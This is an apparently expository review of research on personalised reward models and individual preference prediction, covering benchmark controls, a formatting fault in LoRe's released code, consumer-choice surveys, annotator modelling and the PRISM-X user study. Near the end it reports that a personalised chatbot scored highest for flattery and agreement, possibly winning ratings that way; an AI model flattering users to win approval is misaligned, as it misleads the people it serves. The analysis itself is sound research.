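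The gains on human TL;DR judgments in *PerSPL* are larger, at 5.4 points for MRM and 5.9 for PerSPL. PerSPL uses the same architecture as LoRe but also trains on unlabelled responses, by guessing which of them each person would like. The details of training can change accuracy by several points. When PerSPL was trained without the unlabelled responses and the accompanying penalty, it used the same labels as LoRe but predicted 69.5% of training participants' answers, compared with 65.3% for LoRe.

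LoRe did better on new people (68.4%) than on training participants, even though the new people had given half as many labels. The untuned model was equally accurate on both groups. If LoRe's accuracy came mainly from knowledge of individuals, we would expect it to do better on the training participants. It more likely overfitted to them.

The pooled model in *PerSPL* was also a weak baseline. Its accuracy on TL;DR varied by about 4 points between training runs. On the more diverse version of HelpSteer2, where each simulated person cares mostly about one of five qualities that humans had rated, the pooled model scored 53.1%, while the untuned model scored 62.5%. Both used the same kind of embeddings, so a well-fitted pooled model should have done at least about as well as the untuned one. Beating this baseline is therefore poor evidence of personal taste.

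To test the effect of noise, the researchers randomly flipped a growing share of the HelpSteer2 labels. PerSPL's lead over MRM rose from about 1 point to 6.7 points when they flipped half, even though labels flipped at that rate contain no information about what anyone prefers. At least in this test, much of PerSPL's advantage must have come from something other than learning people's tastes.

PerSPL beat the pooled model by 2.8 points on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from chatbots. This is encouraging because the visitors were real and had supplied only 12 or 25 comparisons each. But there were just 38 people and 571 test comparisons, so the lead amounts to about 16 comparisons. The paper's confidence intervals measure variation over five training runs on the same people, not how much the result would change with different people. MRM did slightly worse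 than the pooled model on these data.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a description of each person and criteria for scoring responses, based on that person's past preferences. It reports an average improvement of about 2.3% on widely used benchmarks, and about 3% more from combining several scorings for each person and adding the preferences of similar people. Some of this further gain may not come from personalization, because averaging several judgments makes any noisy judge more accurate, even if everyone has the same taste. Repeating the procedure with criteria written for somebody else would show how much of the improvement is personal.

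### Shared quality in a personalised benchmark

Shared preferences are hard to remove even from a test designed to measure personal ones. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two responses to each of 2,830 queries from different people. One response followed criteria specific to the person, and the other was written to violate them. Without any information about the person, the language model Gemini 3 Flash picked the response that followed the criteria 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic.

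Ma and colleagues attribute such results to overlap between personal criteria and general ideas of a good response. They argue that the two responses differ mainly in personal preference, and their human raters found the largest gap there. But the raters also scored the responses that followed the criteria 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A model could therefore do well above chance by preferring the more helpful response.

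The personalised models that Ma and colleagues trained scored between 49% and 68%, mostly worse than general reward models. The benchmark has only one query per person, and the researchers had to adapt the models to it, so this isn't a fair test of learning from several comparisons. It does show that a model with personal inputs can still predict personal preferences less accurately than a good model without them.

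### Reward Basis Decomposition on Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues ran the missing controls on the English-language comparisons of 200 Community Alignment annotators, who gave a median of 225 each. They held out 20% of turns for choosing settings and another 20% for testing, keeping all comparisons from a turn in the same split. They fitted their model, Reward Basis Decomposition, with 1 to 20 basis functions and five random seeds.

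The untuned reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out comparisons, and Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 3.0 points. Removing the personal terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, or about six of the 9,010 test comparisons. This is indistinguishable from zero, since the standard deviation across runs was 0.19 points. The whole gain over the untuned model came from the population term.

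The model may have shrunk the personal terms too much for them to help. Eldagla and colleagues had chosen the strongest penalty they tried, and the resulting personal utility functions were very similar to the population's. They therefore repeated the fit with nine penalty strengths, including zero. Without a penalty, the personal terms' contribution was −0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.0024. This is stronger evidence that the personal terms don't help than the original result was, though training still stopped when validation results levelled off, and stopping early also shrinks estimates.

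With one basis function, a personal term can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the population's preferences. It reversed them in 13 of 1,000 fits, so the personal terms were not always negligible, but reversals were too rare to affect average accuracy much. Eldagla and colleagues also looked separately at the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons and the 37 with at least 250, and again found no gain from the personal terms.

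The model could easily have fitted noise instead. LoRe, which has no comparable penalty in the version tested, predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of the held-out ones, 3.2 points worse than the untuned model. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of the training comparisons and 67% of the held-out ones. LoRe's accuracy was within half a point of the untuned model's when it used a single basis function, which gives everyone the same utilities and leaves less room to memorise answers.

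To test the model on new people, Eldagla and colleagues fitted its shared parts to 140 annotators and held those parts fixed. They then estimated only the personal terms for the other 60, averaging over three random seeds.

| Comparisons from each new person | Population term alone | With personal term | Difference (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
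| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Personal terms never improved average accuracy, but the population term was 2.9 points more accurate than the untuned model for people whose answers were not used to fit that term.

The losses at 5 and 10 comparisons are better evidence about the amount of shrinkage than about people's tastes. With the right prior, personal terms shouldn't make predictions worse on average, because a few uninformative answers would hardly move them. The penalty may have been too weak for short histories. If Eldagla and colleagues averaged the loss over a new person's comparisons, as they did in the main fit, a fixed penalty has the same weight against 5 answers as against 50. In a hierarchical model, the penalty would be ten times stronger relative to the average loss with 5 answers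 than with 50.

### What the population term contains

The population term may not describe tastes that people hold everywhere. In a separate fit on a single split, the population term from Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of that dataset's held-out comparisons, while the untuned model predicted 63.6% and the population term from PRISM only 59.8%. The two groups of people may have different preferences, but the datasets also differ in how responses were generated and choices were collected. A model can gain several percentage points by learning which kinds of responses people tend to choose in a particular dataset.

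Always choosing the response with more words would have been right 50.8% of the time on Community Alignment, so length does not explain the population term's accuracy there. When Eldagla and colleagues randomly reversed half of the labels and refitted the model, accuracy fell to about 50% on both datasets, so the population term's accuracy depended on people's real choices.

They also fitted an ordinary logistic regression with one utility function for everyone. It predicted 64.9% of comparisons correctly on Community Alignment and 57.6% on PRISM. The population terms predicted 70.5% and 63.3%, even though they too are a single utility function for each dataset. The difference must come from how they fitted the two models, perhaps from the strength of the penalty. Reward Basis Decomposition would have appeared to gain more than 5 points from personalisation if they had compared it only with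 the logistic regression.

### The PRISM null and sparse labels

On PRISM, the population term raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%. Using a person's own fitted utility function instead of another person's made a difference of about 0.00. Eldagla and colleagues used all 1,029 people in the dataset's published training split, but had only about 15 comparisons per person for fitting.

In their planted-preference tests, they also fitted a separate utility function to each person's 15 comparisons after removing one direction from the PRISM embeddings and adding nothing, which left the data almost unchanged. The separate functions predicted 54% of held-out comparisons correctly, while one function for everyone predicted 57%. With so few answers per person, fitting noise reduced accuracy more than capturing any personal taste improved it.

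Sparse labels are a more plausible explanation for this null result than for the one on Community Alignment, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose personal tastes account for a tenth of the variance behind people's answers, including noise, and are spread evenly over eight directions. The median Community Alignment annotator supplied about 135 comparisons for fitting, from about 45 turns. If everything is roughly normally distributed, a well-tuned model would recover between 37% and 63% of the personal variance, depending on whether the three comparisons from a turn count as one answer or three. It would be 1.3 to 2.2 points more accurate than the population term alone, but Eldagla and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.1 points.

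With 15 comparisons per person, the same model would recover only about 14% of the personal variance on PRISM and gain about 0.6 points. Chance or slightly wrong shrinkage could erase a gain that small. The null result on Community Alignment is therefore good evidence that any tastes this model can represent are weak in those data. The null result on PRISM shows that the available answers didn't support useful personal estimates, but participants may still have had different tastes.

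### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

LoRe's original results looked much better than these. Eldagla and colleagues examined its released code and found that it stored the preferred response as ordinary text but the rejected response as a list. The code turned this list into text before calculating the embeddings, which left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected response. For example, the preferred response might read *Use olive oil*, while the rejected one read *['Use butter']*.

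The model could therefore identify the preferred response by its formatting. Since the held-out comparisons had the same fault, accuracy reached about 98%. All the basis functions converged on the direction that detected the formatting. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses in the same way and discarded turns without a rejected response, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as the untuned model's. They say that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected the published accuracies.

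A population-only control would have shown that the 98% accuracy didn't come from individual differences, because the model gave everyone the same "preference" for text without brackets. But the control couldn't have revealed that this preference was false. To detect that, researchers have to inspect the text that enters the model or notice that the accuracy is higher than people's own consistency would allow.

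Eldagla and colleagues found a second fault in the same code. LoRe uses the untuned reward model's scoring direction as a reference, but the code loaded a column from an internal layer instead, so the reported baseline was not the real reward model. They corrected both faults before running their own comparison.

The formatting fault doesn't appear to have affected the later comparisons in the table. *PerSPL* reran LoRe from its released code on other datasets, where its accuracy on human comparisons was between 65% and 82%. The VRF experiments included LoRe on PRISM, where it scored 60.0%, far below what the formatting cue would allow. Cai and colleagues also trained MRM on PRISM. If they used LoRe's preprocessing, those experiments need to be rerun with correct formatting, but the MRM results in the table don't depend on PRISM.

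### How far the null results extend

Eldagla and colleagues tested only one frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and they acknowledge that real individual preferences may be weaker than the ones they planted, or may be encoded differently. Their personal terms are also linear, so these terms can capture a taste that varies with the prompt only if the embeddings already represent that taste as a single quality.

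The choice of annotators may also have hidden some disagreement. The study left out the non-English part of Community Alignment, which is about two thirds of the dataset. French, Italian, Brazilian and American annotators may differ more from one another than people who wrote in English do. Including everyone would test this, although a model with one population term per country might then explain much of the difference without personal terms.

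The VRF experiments provide a partial independent check on the null result for PRISM, because they used a different language model and adjusted all of its parameters instead of freezing it. On PRISM, the pooled model scored 60.1%, LoRe 60.0%, PAL 60.8% and VPL, an earlier variational method, 59.2%. None of the three personalised models was clearly better than the pooled one, so freezing the embeddings is unlikely to be the only reason for the null result. VRF itself did better, and increasing its language model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points. The same check on Community Alignment would be more informative, because its annotators gave enough comparisons for moderate personal tastes to show up.

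## Predicting held-out answers in consumer surveys and text labelling

Market researchers were predicting each person's choices from about a dozen of their answers long before anyone trained a reward model. In one of their surveys, personal terms improved predictions far more than they did on PRISM or Community Alignment.

### Choosing an electricity supplier

Revelt and Train analysed a survey in which 361 residential customers each made up to 12 choices among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. The suppliers differed in contract length, in whether the price was fixed, varied with the time of day or varied with the season, and in whether the supplier was the customer's local utility, a well-known company or an unfamiliar one. Revelt and Train fitted a mixed logit to all but each customer's last choice. They then predicted that choice both from the population distribution alone and after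 conditioning on the customer's earlier choices.

Using the population distribution alone, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier each customer went on to choose, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Conditioning on the customer's earlier choices raised the average to 0.50. The probability rose for 260 customers, by 0.26 on average, and fell for the other 101, by 0.12 on average. Both predictions came from the same fitted model, so the improvement can't be due to better knowledge of what customers in general like.

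Revelt and Train suggest several reasons why predictions got worse for some customers. The survey's designers made each set of offers quite different from the others, so the last choice could involve a trade-off that a customer hadn't faced before. The model also left out features that had no significant effect on average, although some customers may have cared about them. Even if everyone's tastes were estimated exactly, some predictions would get worse by chance. A customer with a 70% chance of choosing one supplier will choose a different one three times in ten, and the personal prediction then often looks worse than one based on the whole population.

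The average probability has the drawback of rewarding overconfidence. If someone chooses the first of two options 70% of the time, a model that correctly predicts 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a model that predicts 100% scores 0.70. When Revelt and Train replaced the full range of tastes a customer might have with a single best estimate, which makes predictions more confident, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.55.

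Huber and Train avoided this problem by also counting how often the most probable supplier was the one the customer chose. They used the same customers and the same held-out choice, but let sensitivity to price vary between people and let all the tastes be correlated. Their classical estimates predicted the right supplier for 261 of the 361 customers (72%), and their Bayesian estimates for 256 (71%). The two methods made the same prediction for more than 96% of customers, so the difference of five customers is no reason to prefer either.

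Neither paper gives the equivalent figure for the population distribution alone, but the 0.35 roughly bounds it. If the population model's probabilities were well calibrated, so that options given a 40% probability were chosen 40% of the time, people would have chosen the option with the highest predicted probability between 35% and 52% of the time. Personal estimates therefore probably added at least 20 percentage points to accuracy.

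Letting the tastes be correlated may have helped, because one answer can then inform several estimates. In Huber and Train's results, customers who were more sensitive to price tended to put less value on staying with their local utility. Differences in how consistently customers answered can't alone explain this correlation (0.65), because a more consistent customer would appear to care more about both price and the local utility.

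### How few questions are enough

Long questionnaires lower response rates and may bias the answers, so market researchers have good reason to ask fewer questions. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues, 1996) tested how well a hierarchical model works when answers are missing. People rated complete product descriptions, and the researchers randomly deleted some of the ratings before fitting the model. Fitting a separate least-squares model for each person requires more ratings than there are product features. The hierarchical model could estimate individual tastes with fewer ratings because it also used information from other people.

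How many questions a survey can drop depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Lenk and colleagues calculated the best way to spend a fixed budget when everyone rates the same products. If tastes vary a lot compared with the noise in the ratings, it is better to recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions. This result applies to estimates of the population, and the best design for estimating individuals can be different.

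When the total number of ratings is fixed, asking more people fewer questions improves the estimate of the population mean but worsens the estimates of individual tastes. Suppose a researcher can collect 1,000 ratings that each measure a single taste directly, and that the taste and the noise both have a variance of 1. With ten ratings from each of 100 people, the standard error of the population mean is 0.10, and the model recovers 91% of the variance in taste between people. With two ratings from each of 500 people, the standard error falls to 0.05, but the model recovers only 67% of that variance.

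The strength of shrinkage also affects accuracy. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* (Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia, 2007) compares hierarchical Bayes with a method that also pulls individual estimates towards the population mean, but by a different amount, and finds that their accuracy differs. Huber and Train's two methods agreed so closely because they assumed the same model and shrank individual estimates by nearly the same amount.

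### Why designed features make personal terms easier to estimate

The electricity customers each supplied about 11 choices for fitting, and the PRISM participants in the study by Eldagla and colleagues each supplied about 15 comparisons. A choice among four options is more informative than a comparison, but this is unlikely to explain why personal terms helped so much for the electricity customers and not at all for the PRISM participants.

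The designers of the electricity survey had already described every offer by a few features, so Revelt and Train only had to estimate five tastes for each customer. A reward model has to learn both which features of a text matter and how much each person cares about them from a few answers per person.

The designers could also make the offers differ on the features they wanted to study. With ordinary text, many comparisons provide no information about a particular taste. If a person hates bullet points, but only one pair in five contains a response with bullet points and one without, 15 comparisons provide about three useful answers. Even in those three, the person may choose based on other differences, such as accuracy or length.

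Revelt and Train could also estimate how much each taste varied in the population, because all the customers judged the same features. This variation is harder to estimate when people write their own prompts and so judge different responses.

Tastes in electricity contracts also vary widely, partly because people's circumstances differ. A household that uses most of its electricity at night saves money on a tariff that is cheap at night, while others pay more. The average customer would pay about a quarter of a cent more per kilowatt-hour to shorten a contract by a year, but the fitted distribution implies that 29% prefer longer contracts, which protect them from price rises. People may disagree less about chatbot responses, since most want correct, readable answers.

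A survey can't measure tastes for features that its designers left out. The customers also made all their choices in one sitting, so the successful predictions don't show that their tastes would have been the same a month later.

### Annotator embeddings and rating habits

Text-labelling researchers predict how a particular annotator will label a text, for example as offensive or harmless. Deng and colleagues tested their annotator embeddings on eight datasets and reported improvements on six. The table gives accuracy for one of their language models, BERT base, on the five datasets with more than 50 annotators. "Label average" is a second vector for each annotator, based only on how often that annotator used each label.

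| Task | Labels per annotator | Text only | With annotator embedding | With label average | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 41 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 43.9% | 40.8% |
| Emotion | 2,361 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 68.5% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 133 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Speaker's belief | 24 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
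| Offensive language | 60 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |

The largest gain was on sentiment, where using both vectors raised accuracy by 17 points for BERT base and by 21 for a larger model. On other tasks, the vectors sometimes lowered accuracy. Using both on humour lowered BERT base's accuracy by 0.4 points, and using the annotator embedding alone lowered RoBERTa large's by 2.4. For new annotators, who had supplied no labels, the embedding lowered accuracy on all five tasks.

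Much of the gain on sentiment may come from how each person uses the rating scale, such as nearly always choosing "neutral". The label average captures only these habits, yet it improved accuracy more than the annotator embedding did. Knowing these habits doesn't help predict which of two texts a person would prefer, so gains on rating tasks are a poor guide to how much personal terms would help with comparisons.

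The humour task is the closest to preference data, because annotators chose the funnier of two texts or declared a tie. The annotator embedding gained 3.9 points there with 133 labels per person, and some of that gain may come from differences in how often people declared ties.

How well a model appears to predict individual answers also depends on the scoring rule. If 70% of annotators call a text offensive, a model that gives every annotator a 70% chance of doing so scores perfectly on a measure that compares only overall proportions, even though it doesn't identify which annotators will. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements competition, whose organisers added a separate evaluation of how well systems predict individual annotators' labels.

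### Demographics or identity

If people of the same age or gender judged texts alike, a model could predict someone's labels without having seen any of them. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps a model that already has a separate output layer for each annotator. They added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. Their data came from 5,002 people who had judged whether online comments were toxic, with an average of 22 labels each.

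The extra layers could have improved predictions just by making the model more flexible, so the researchers also trained models after shuffling people between groups at random. Performance was about the same in every case. For women, the average score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that weights both labels equally. No difference for any group was statistically significant. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that individuals resemble their group's average.

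The models had already learned from each annotator's own answers, so demographics could still help when a person has supplied no labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that case too in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including judgments of politeness and offensiveness, with labels from 2,614 annotators. The input was either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics, identification number or both.

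For new texts and familiar annotators, demographics improved predictions a little and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither improved noticeably on the text alone. The small benefit from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education, which worked like an identification number.

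The gain therefore came from knowing who the annotator was, which includes their rating habits as well as their opinions. Four of the five tasks used five-point scales. Removing each person's usual level and spread of ratings before fitting the model would show how much of the gain came from their reactions to particular texts.

Results also depend on how a model represents identity. Deng and colleagues found that putting an identification number before the text lowered BERT base's accuracy on sentiment by 8 points, whereas the 2025 study found that it helped Llama on the same underlying dataset. When an experiment shows no benefit from identity, the method may have been unable to learn from it.

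### People who disagree with others

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines which annotators models predict badly, using 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The labels were ratings or yes/no judgments on subjects such as hate speech, humour and emotion. The algorithms included networks with a separate head for each annotator, recommender systems, a general-purpose model for tabular data and three kinds of simple average. The researchers kept up to 10,000 texts and 500 annotators from each dataset and held out 5% of the labels.

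They calculated three numbers for each annotator:

- Disagreement is the share of other annotators who labelled a text differently, averaged over the texts this person labelled.
- Sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the person didn't label.
- Error is the mean squared error of an algorithm's predictions for the person, divided by the square of the scale's range.

They then fitted a regression across all people, datasets and algorithms:

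error = average for this algorithm and dataset + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × log(1 + held-out labels) + remainder

The researchers expressed disagreement, sparsity and the logarithm in standard deviations from the dataset's mean. The estimate of β_D was 0.025, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.033. For yes/no labels and predictions, this would mean 2.5 more mistakes per hundred predictions for someone one standard deviation above average in disagreement. The estimate of β_S was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003, so predictions were not detectably worse for people who gave fewer labels. Both results changed little when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

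The finding about disagreement is probably robust and, if anything, understated. In many of the datasets a text has fewer than four labels on average, including the person's own, so the disagreement score often compares a person with only one or two others per text. Random error in the score tends to make β_D too small. However, some people may have high scores because they labelled unusually divisive texts.

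The finding about sparsity is much weaker evidence, especially about people with very few labels. In a dataset with 10,000 texts, going from 5 labels to 50 changes sparsity by 0.45 percentage points, while going from 50 to 500 changes it by 4.5. The regression therefore assumes that the second increase has ten times the effect of the first. But in Revelt and Train's simulation, most of the improvement came from the first ten choices.

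People with few labels also had little influence on the result, because the regression gave more weight to people with more held-out labels, and someone with 10 labels had about half a held-out label on average. The term for held-out labels may also have absorbed some of the effect of the number of training labels, because people with more training labels usually had more held-out labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues included the term because their method of splitting the data made the two counts depend on each other.

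### Three explanations

Suppose an annotator disagrees with the majority on 40% of texts, while most annotators disagree on 10%. A model might predict this annotator's labels badly because it shrinks personal terms too much. For instance, the annotator may consistently object to swearing that others ignore, and the model may predict a reaction halfway between theirs and the majority's. In that case, more labels from the same annotator should improve the predictions.

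The annotator may instead give noisier answers. Xu and Jurgens cite Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. For yes/no labels, that would happen if people gave their less usual answer about 15% of the time. Suppose everyone has the same opinions, but a careful person mistakenly gives the opposite answer 5% of the time and a careless person does so 25% of the time. The careful person would disagree with a typical annotator 19% of the time, and the careless person 33%. Even a perfect model would make five times as many errors predicting the careless person's answers.

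Or the personal terms may add little for anyone. One of the 15 algorithms predicts the average of a text's training labels for everybody, so its predictions are worse for people far from that average. More complicated algorithms could behave similarly if they learned mostly from the text. The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues removed the simple averages, but the remaining algorithms may still have learned little about individuals.

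The lack of an effect of sparsity fits this last explanation best, because extra labels can't help a model that doesn't use them. But it is also compatible with too much shrinkage. Pulling predictions towards the majority does little harm to accuracy for people with conventional views, so having few labels should mainly reduce accuracy for people with unusual views. The regression has no term for the interaction between number of labels and unusualness of views. Personal terms also can't be useless on all 46 datasets, since Lowmanstone and colleagues included the sentiment data on which Deng and colleagues found their largest gain.

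Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, give another reason not to treat all dissenting annotators alike. They found that annotators differ in how many emotions they tend to select and in where they draw the line between neighbouring emotions. A model could learn either pattern if the person is consistent. They also found that missing labels can look like disagreement. One annotator named an emotion in only 184 of 1,677 passages from a novel, while another did so in 1,593. Lowmanstone and colleagues avoided counting blanks as opinions by comparing only labels that people had given.

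Further tests could separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | Removing personal terms makes predictions for dissenters... | More labels from dissenters... | Repeat agreement of dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much shrinkage | Worse | Improve predictions | High |
| Noisier answers | No worse, or better | Make little difference | Low |
| Personal terms add little for anyone | No worse, as for everyone else | Make little difference | High or low |

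The first test needs only existing data. For each annotator, researchers would subtract the full model's error from the population-only control's error, then check whether the difference rises with disagreement. They could repeat this with weaker shrinkage, which should improve predictions for people with unusual but consistent opinions and worsen them for people who answer carelessly.

Measuring noise requires asking some annotators to label the same texts again. If a person's opinion stays the same and the errors in their two labels are independent, half the average squared difference between the labels equals the variance of their noise. Subtracting this from the model's mean squared error leaves the part that a better model could remove. For example, if the mean squared error is 0.12 and the average squared difference is 0.10, noise accounts for 0.05 and a better model could remove up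 to 0.07.

Researchers could test whether more labels help by randomly deleting some of each annotator's labels and refitting the models, as Lenk and colleagues did with product ratings. Comparing predictions for the same person with 10 labels and with 50 avoids the problem that people who label a lot may differ from those who label little. It would also test Lowmanstone and colleagues' suggestion that people who withhold their data are unlikely to get much worse predictions. They acknowledge that a correlation can't confirm this.

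## Testing personalised models on the people who supplied the labels

Held-out accuracy is measured on existing responses, but developers want to use the estimated utilities to write new ones. A model that chooses well between two given texts may still write a third that the person dislikes. A more direct test is to adapt a language model to a person's labels, have it write new responses, and ask the same person whether they prefer them. The comparison should include a pooled model, as in held-out tests.

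### Four models for returning PRISM participants

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back in September 2025, almost two years after they had given their ratings. The 530 who returned came from 52 countries. Each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- The personal model used P-DPO, with ten learned user tokens for each person.
- The pooled model used ordinary DPO on the same comparisons, without user tokens.
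- The prompted model read a description of the participant. For a random half of the participants this contained only demographic details. For the rest it also contained their own statement of how an AI should behave and a summary of their PRISM choices by GPT-4o.
- The generic model had no extra training and no information about the participant.

All four models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, except that the prompted model had 70 billion parameters for half of the participants. Every model had instructions to answer in about 50 words.

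Participants discussed the three kinds of topic from the original study and a new one, their emotional wellbeing. For each topic they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four models' responses and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models' positions and gave them new labels for every topic.

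### The personal model against the pooled one

In the table, the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the personal and pooled models. Kirk and colleagues adjusted it for multiple comparisons.

| | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted | Adjusted p, personal against pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen after the first response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% | .054 |
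| Final rating, relative to generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 | .035 |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 | .309 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 | .052 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but the personal model was only slightly ahead of the pooled one. When participants chose between the two tuned models after the first response, they chose the personal one 53% of the time. It also led by 1.46 points in the final ratings, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.8. The rankings showed no significant difference between the two. In a statistical model fitted to the complete rankings, the personal model has a 51% chance of ranking above the pooled one and a 59% chance of ranking above the generic one.

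The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings over the generic model. Inconsistent answers can't explain why the personal model added so little beyond that. As reported earlier, participants often rated one model highest and ranked another first, but this noise affected every comparison, and the tuned models still received higher ratings than the generic one.

All four measures favour the personal model. This is less convincing than four separate studies would be, because the same people gave all the answers, mostly about the same conversations.

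Participants also found it hard to tell which model had been adapted to them. When they chose which first response felt most personalised, their choices did not differ significantly between the personal and pooled models (p = .22). In 79% of cases they chose the response they also liked best, so they may have been judging quality more than personalisation.

### Failed responses

Technical failures make the lead in ratings less certain. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message instead of a response, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. Failing on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues corrected for this in the main analysis, but the size of the lead depends on the correction they used.

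| Treatment of errors | Personal model's lead over the pooled model, in rating points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0 |
| Statistical correction (main analysis) | 1.5 |
| Remove conversations with errors | 0.9 |
| Remove every topic in which any model failed | 0.7 |
| Remove every participant who met an error | 0.4 |

The last row covers 399 people and has a standard error of about 0.8, so the lead could easily be zero. One reason for the decline may be that participants compared the models side by side. When one model failed on the first turn, the ratings of working models rose by 1.7 points. The pooled model's failures therefore raised the personal model's ratings, and the main correction doesn't remove that effect.

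The personal model's lead in first-response choices is steadier. The odds of choosing it over the pooled model were 1.12 to 1 in the main analysis and 1.13 to 1 among the 399 people who encountered no errors. The second estimate is also less certain because it is based on fewer people.

### Longer answers

The two tuned models wrote longer first responses, averaging 355 characters compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Length strongly predicted choices, with each extra 100 characters multiplying a response's odds of selection by 1.57. Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with length as an additional variable.

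| Compared with the generic model | Personal, before → after | Pooled, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being chosen after the first response | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 |
| Final rating | +5.78 → +3.26 | +4.33 → +2.54 |

The personal model kept a significant advantage over the generic model on all three measures. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that adapting to individuals does more than lengthen the answers. But the pooled model also kept an advantage in rankings and ratings, so some of the personal model's remaining advantage came from everyone's labels.

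The comparison between the two tuned models is more informative, although Kirk and colleagues report no significance test for it after adjusting for length. The personal model's lead in first-response choices was unchanged, as expected, because the two models' first responses were equally long. Its lead in the ratings halved to about 0.7 points, and its lead in the rankings disappeared. The adjustment may be too strong for ratings and rankings, because people may talk longer to a model they already like.

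The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings also disappeared after the adjustment, so its main problem was probably its short answers. Its result is weak evidence against personalising with descriptions, especially because Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts and expect the method to work better with stronger models.

### Possible reasons for the small lead

The old labels may have been too sparse. P-DPO estimated ten weights for each participant, too many to recover well from the few comparisons most PRISM participants had given. Kirk and colleagues also trained for a single pass through the data, which may have left each person's weights near their starting values. The PRISM participants all supplied similar amounts of data, so a good way to test whether sparse labels were the problem would be to collect many more from some of them and train the model again.

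Participants' tastes may have changed in two years, even though nearly all of them still endorsed their earlier, general descriptions of how an AI should behave. Or their tastes may have stayed the same but become less relevant, because the four systems they compared in 2025 were built on closely related models and probably gave more similar answers than the 21 language models in the original ratings.

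A model trained on pooled data can also adapt to individuals through their prompts. Suppose people who ask about abortion usually want a neutral answer, while people who ask for comfort want warmth. The model can learn both patterns, and will then seem personal to anyone who asks questions typical of people with their tastes. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small gap, since participants may have returned to the topics they raised in 2023.

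The personal model's lead in ratings was −0.3 points when people could talk about anything, 1.6 for emotional wellbeing, 1.8 for personal values and 2.7 for controversial subjects. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences between topics may be due to chance, or personal tokens may be more useful on subjects where people disagree. Prompts also carry information about people, and giving everyone the same prompts would leave the tokens as the only source of it.

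Participants' tastes may also have differed little in the first place, at least for answers of 50 words. This would fit the null result for Reward Basis Decomposition on Community Alignment.

### Another person's tokens

Even a reliable lead over the pooled model would not show that the personal tokens had captured individual tastes, because the two models differ in more than personalisation. P-DPO has extra shared parameters and calculates two losses for each comparison, either of which could make its responses better for everyone. GPT-5.4, which graded the conversations, gave the personal model the highest average scores of the four for flattery and agreement, for acting like a friend, and for specific answers. Participants in general gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, so the personal model may have beaten the pooled one by providing slightly more of what most people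 like.

An other-person control would test this by having each participant compare the P-DPO model using their own tokens with the same model using a stranger's. If participants liked both equally, the lead over the pooled model would not be due to their individual tastes. Kirk and colleagues could also have used P-DPO's generic tokens to add a population-only control without training another model.

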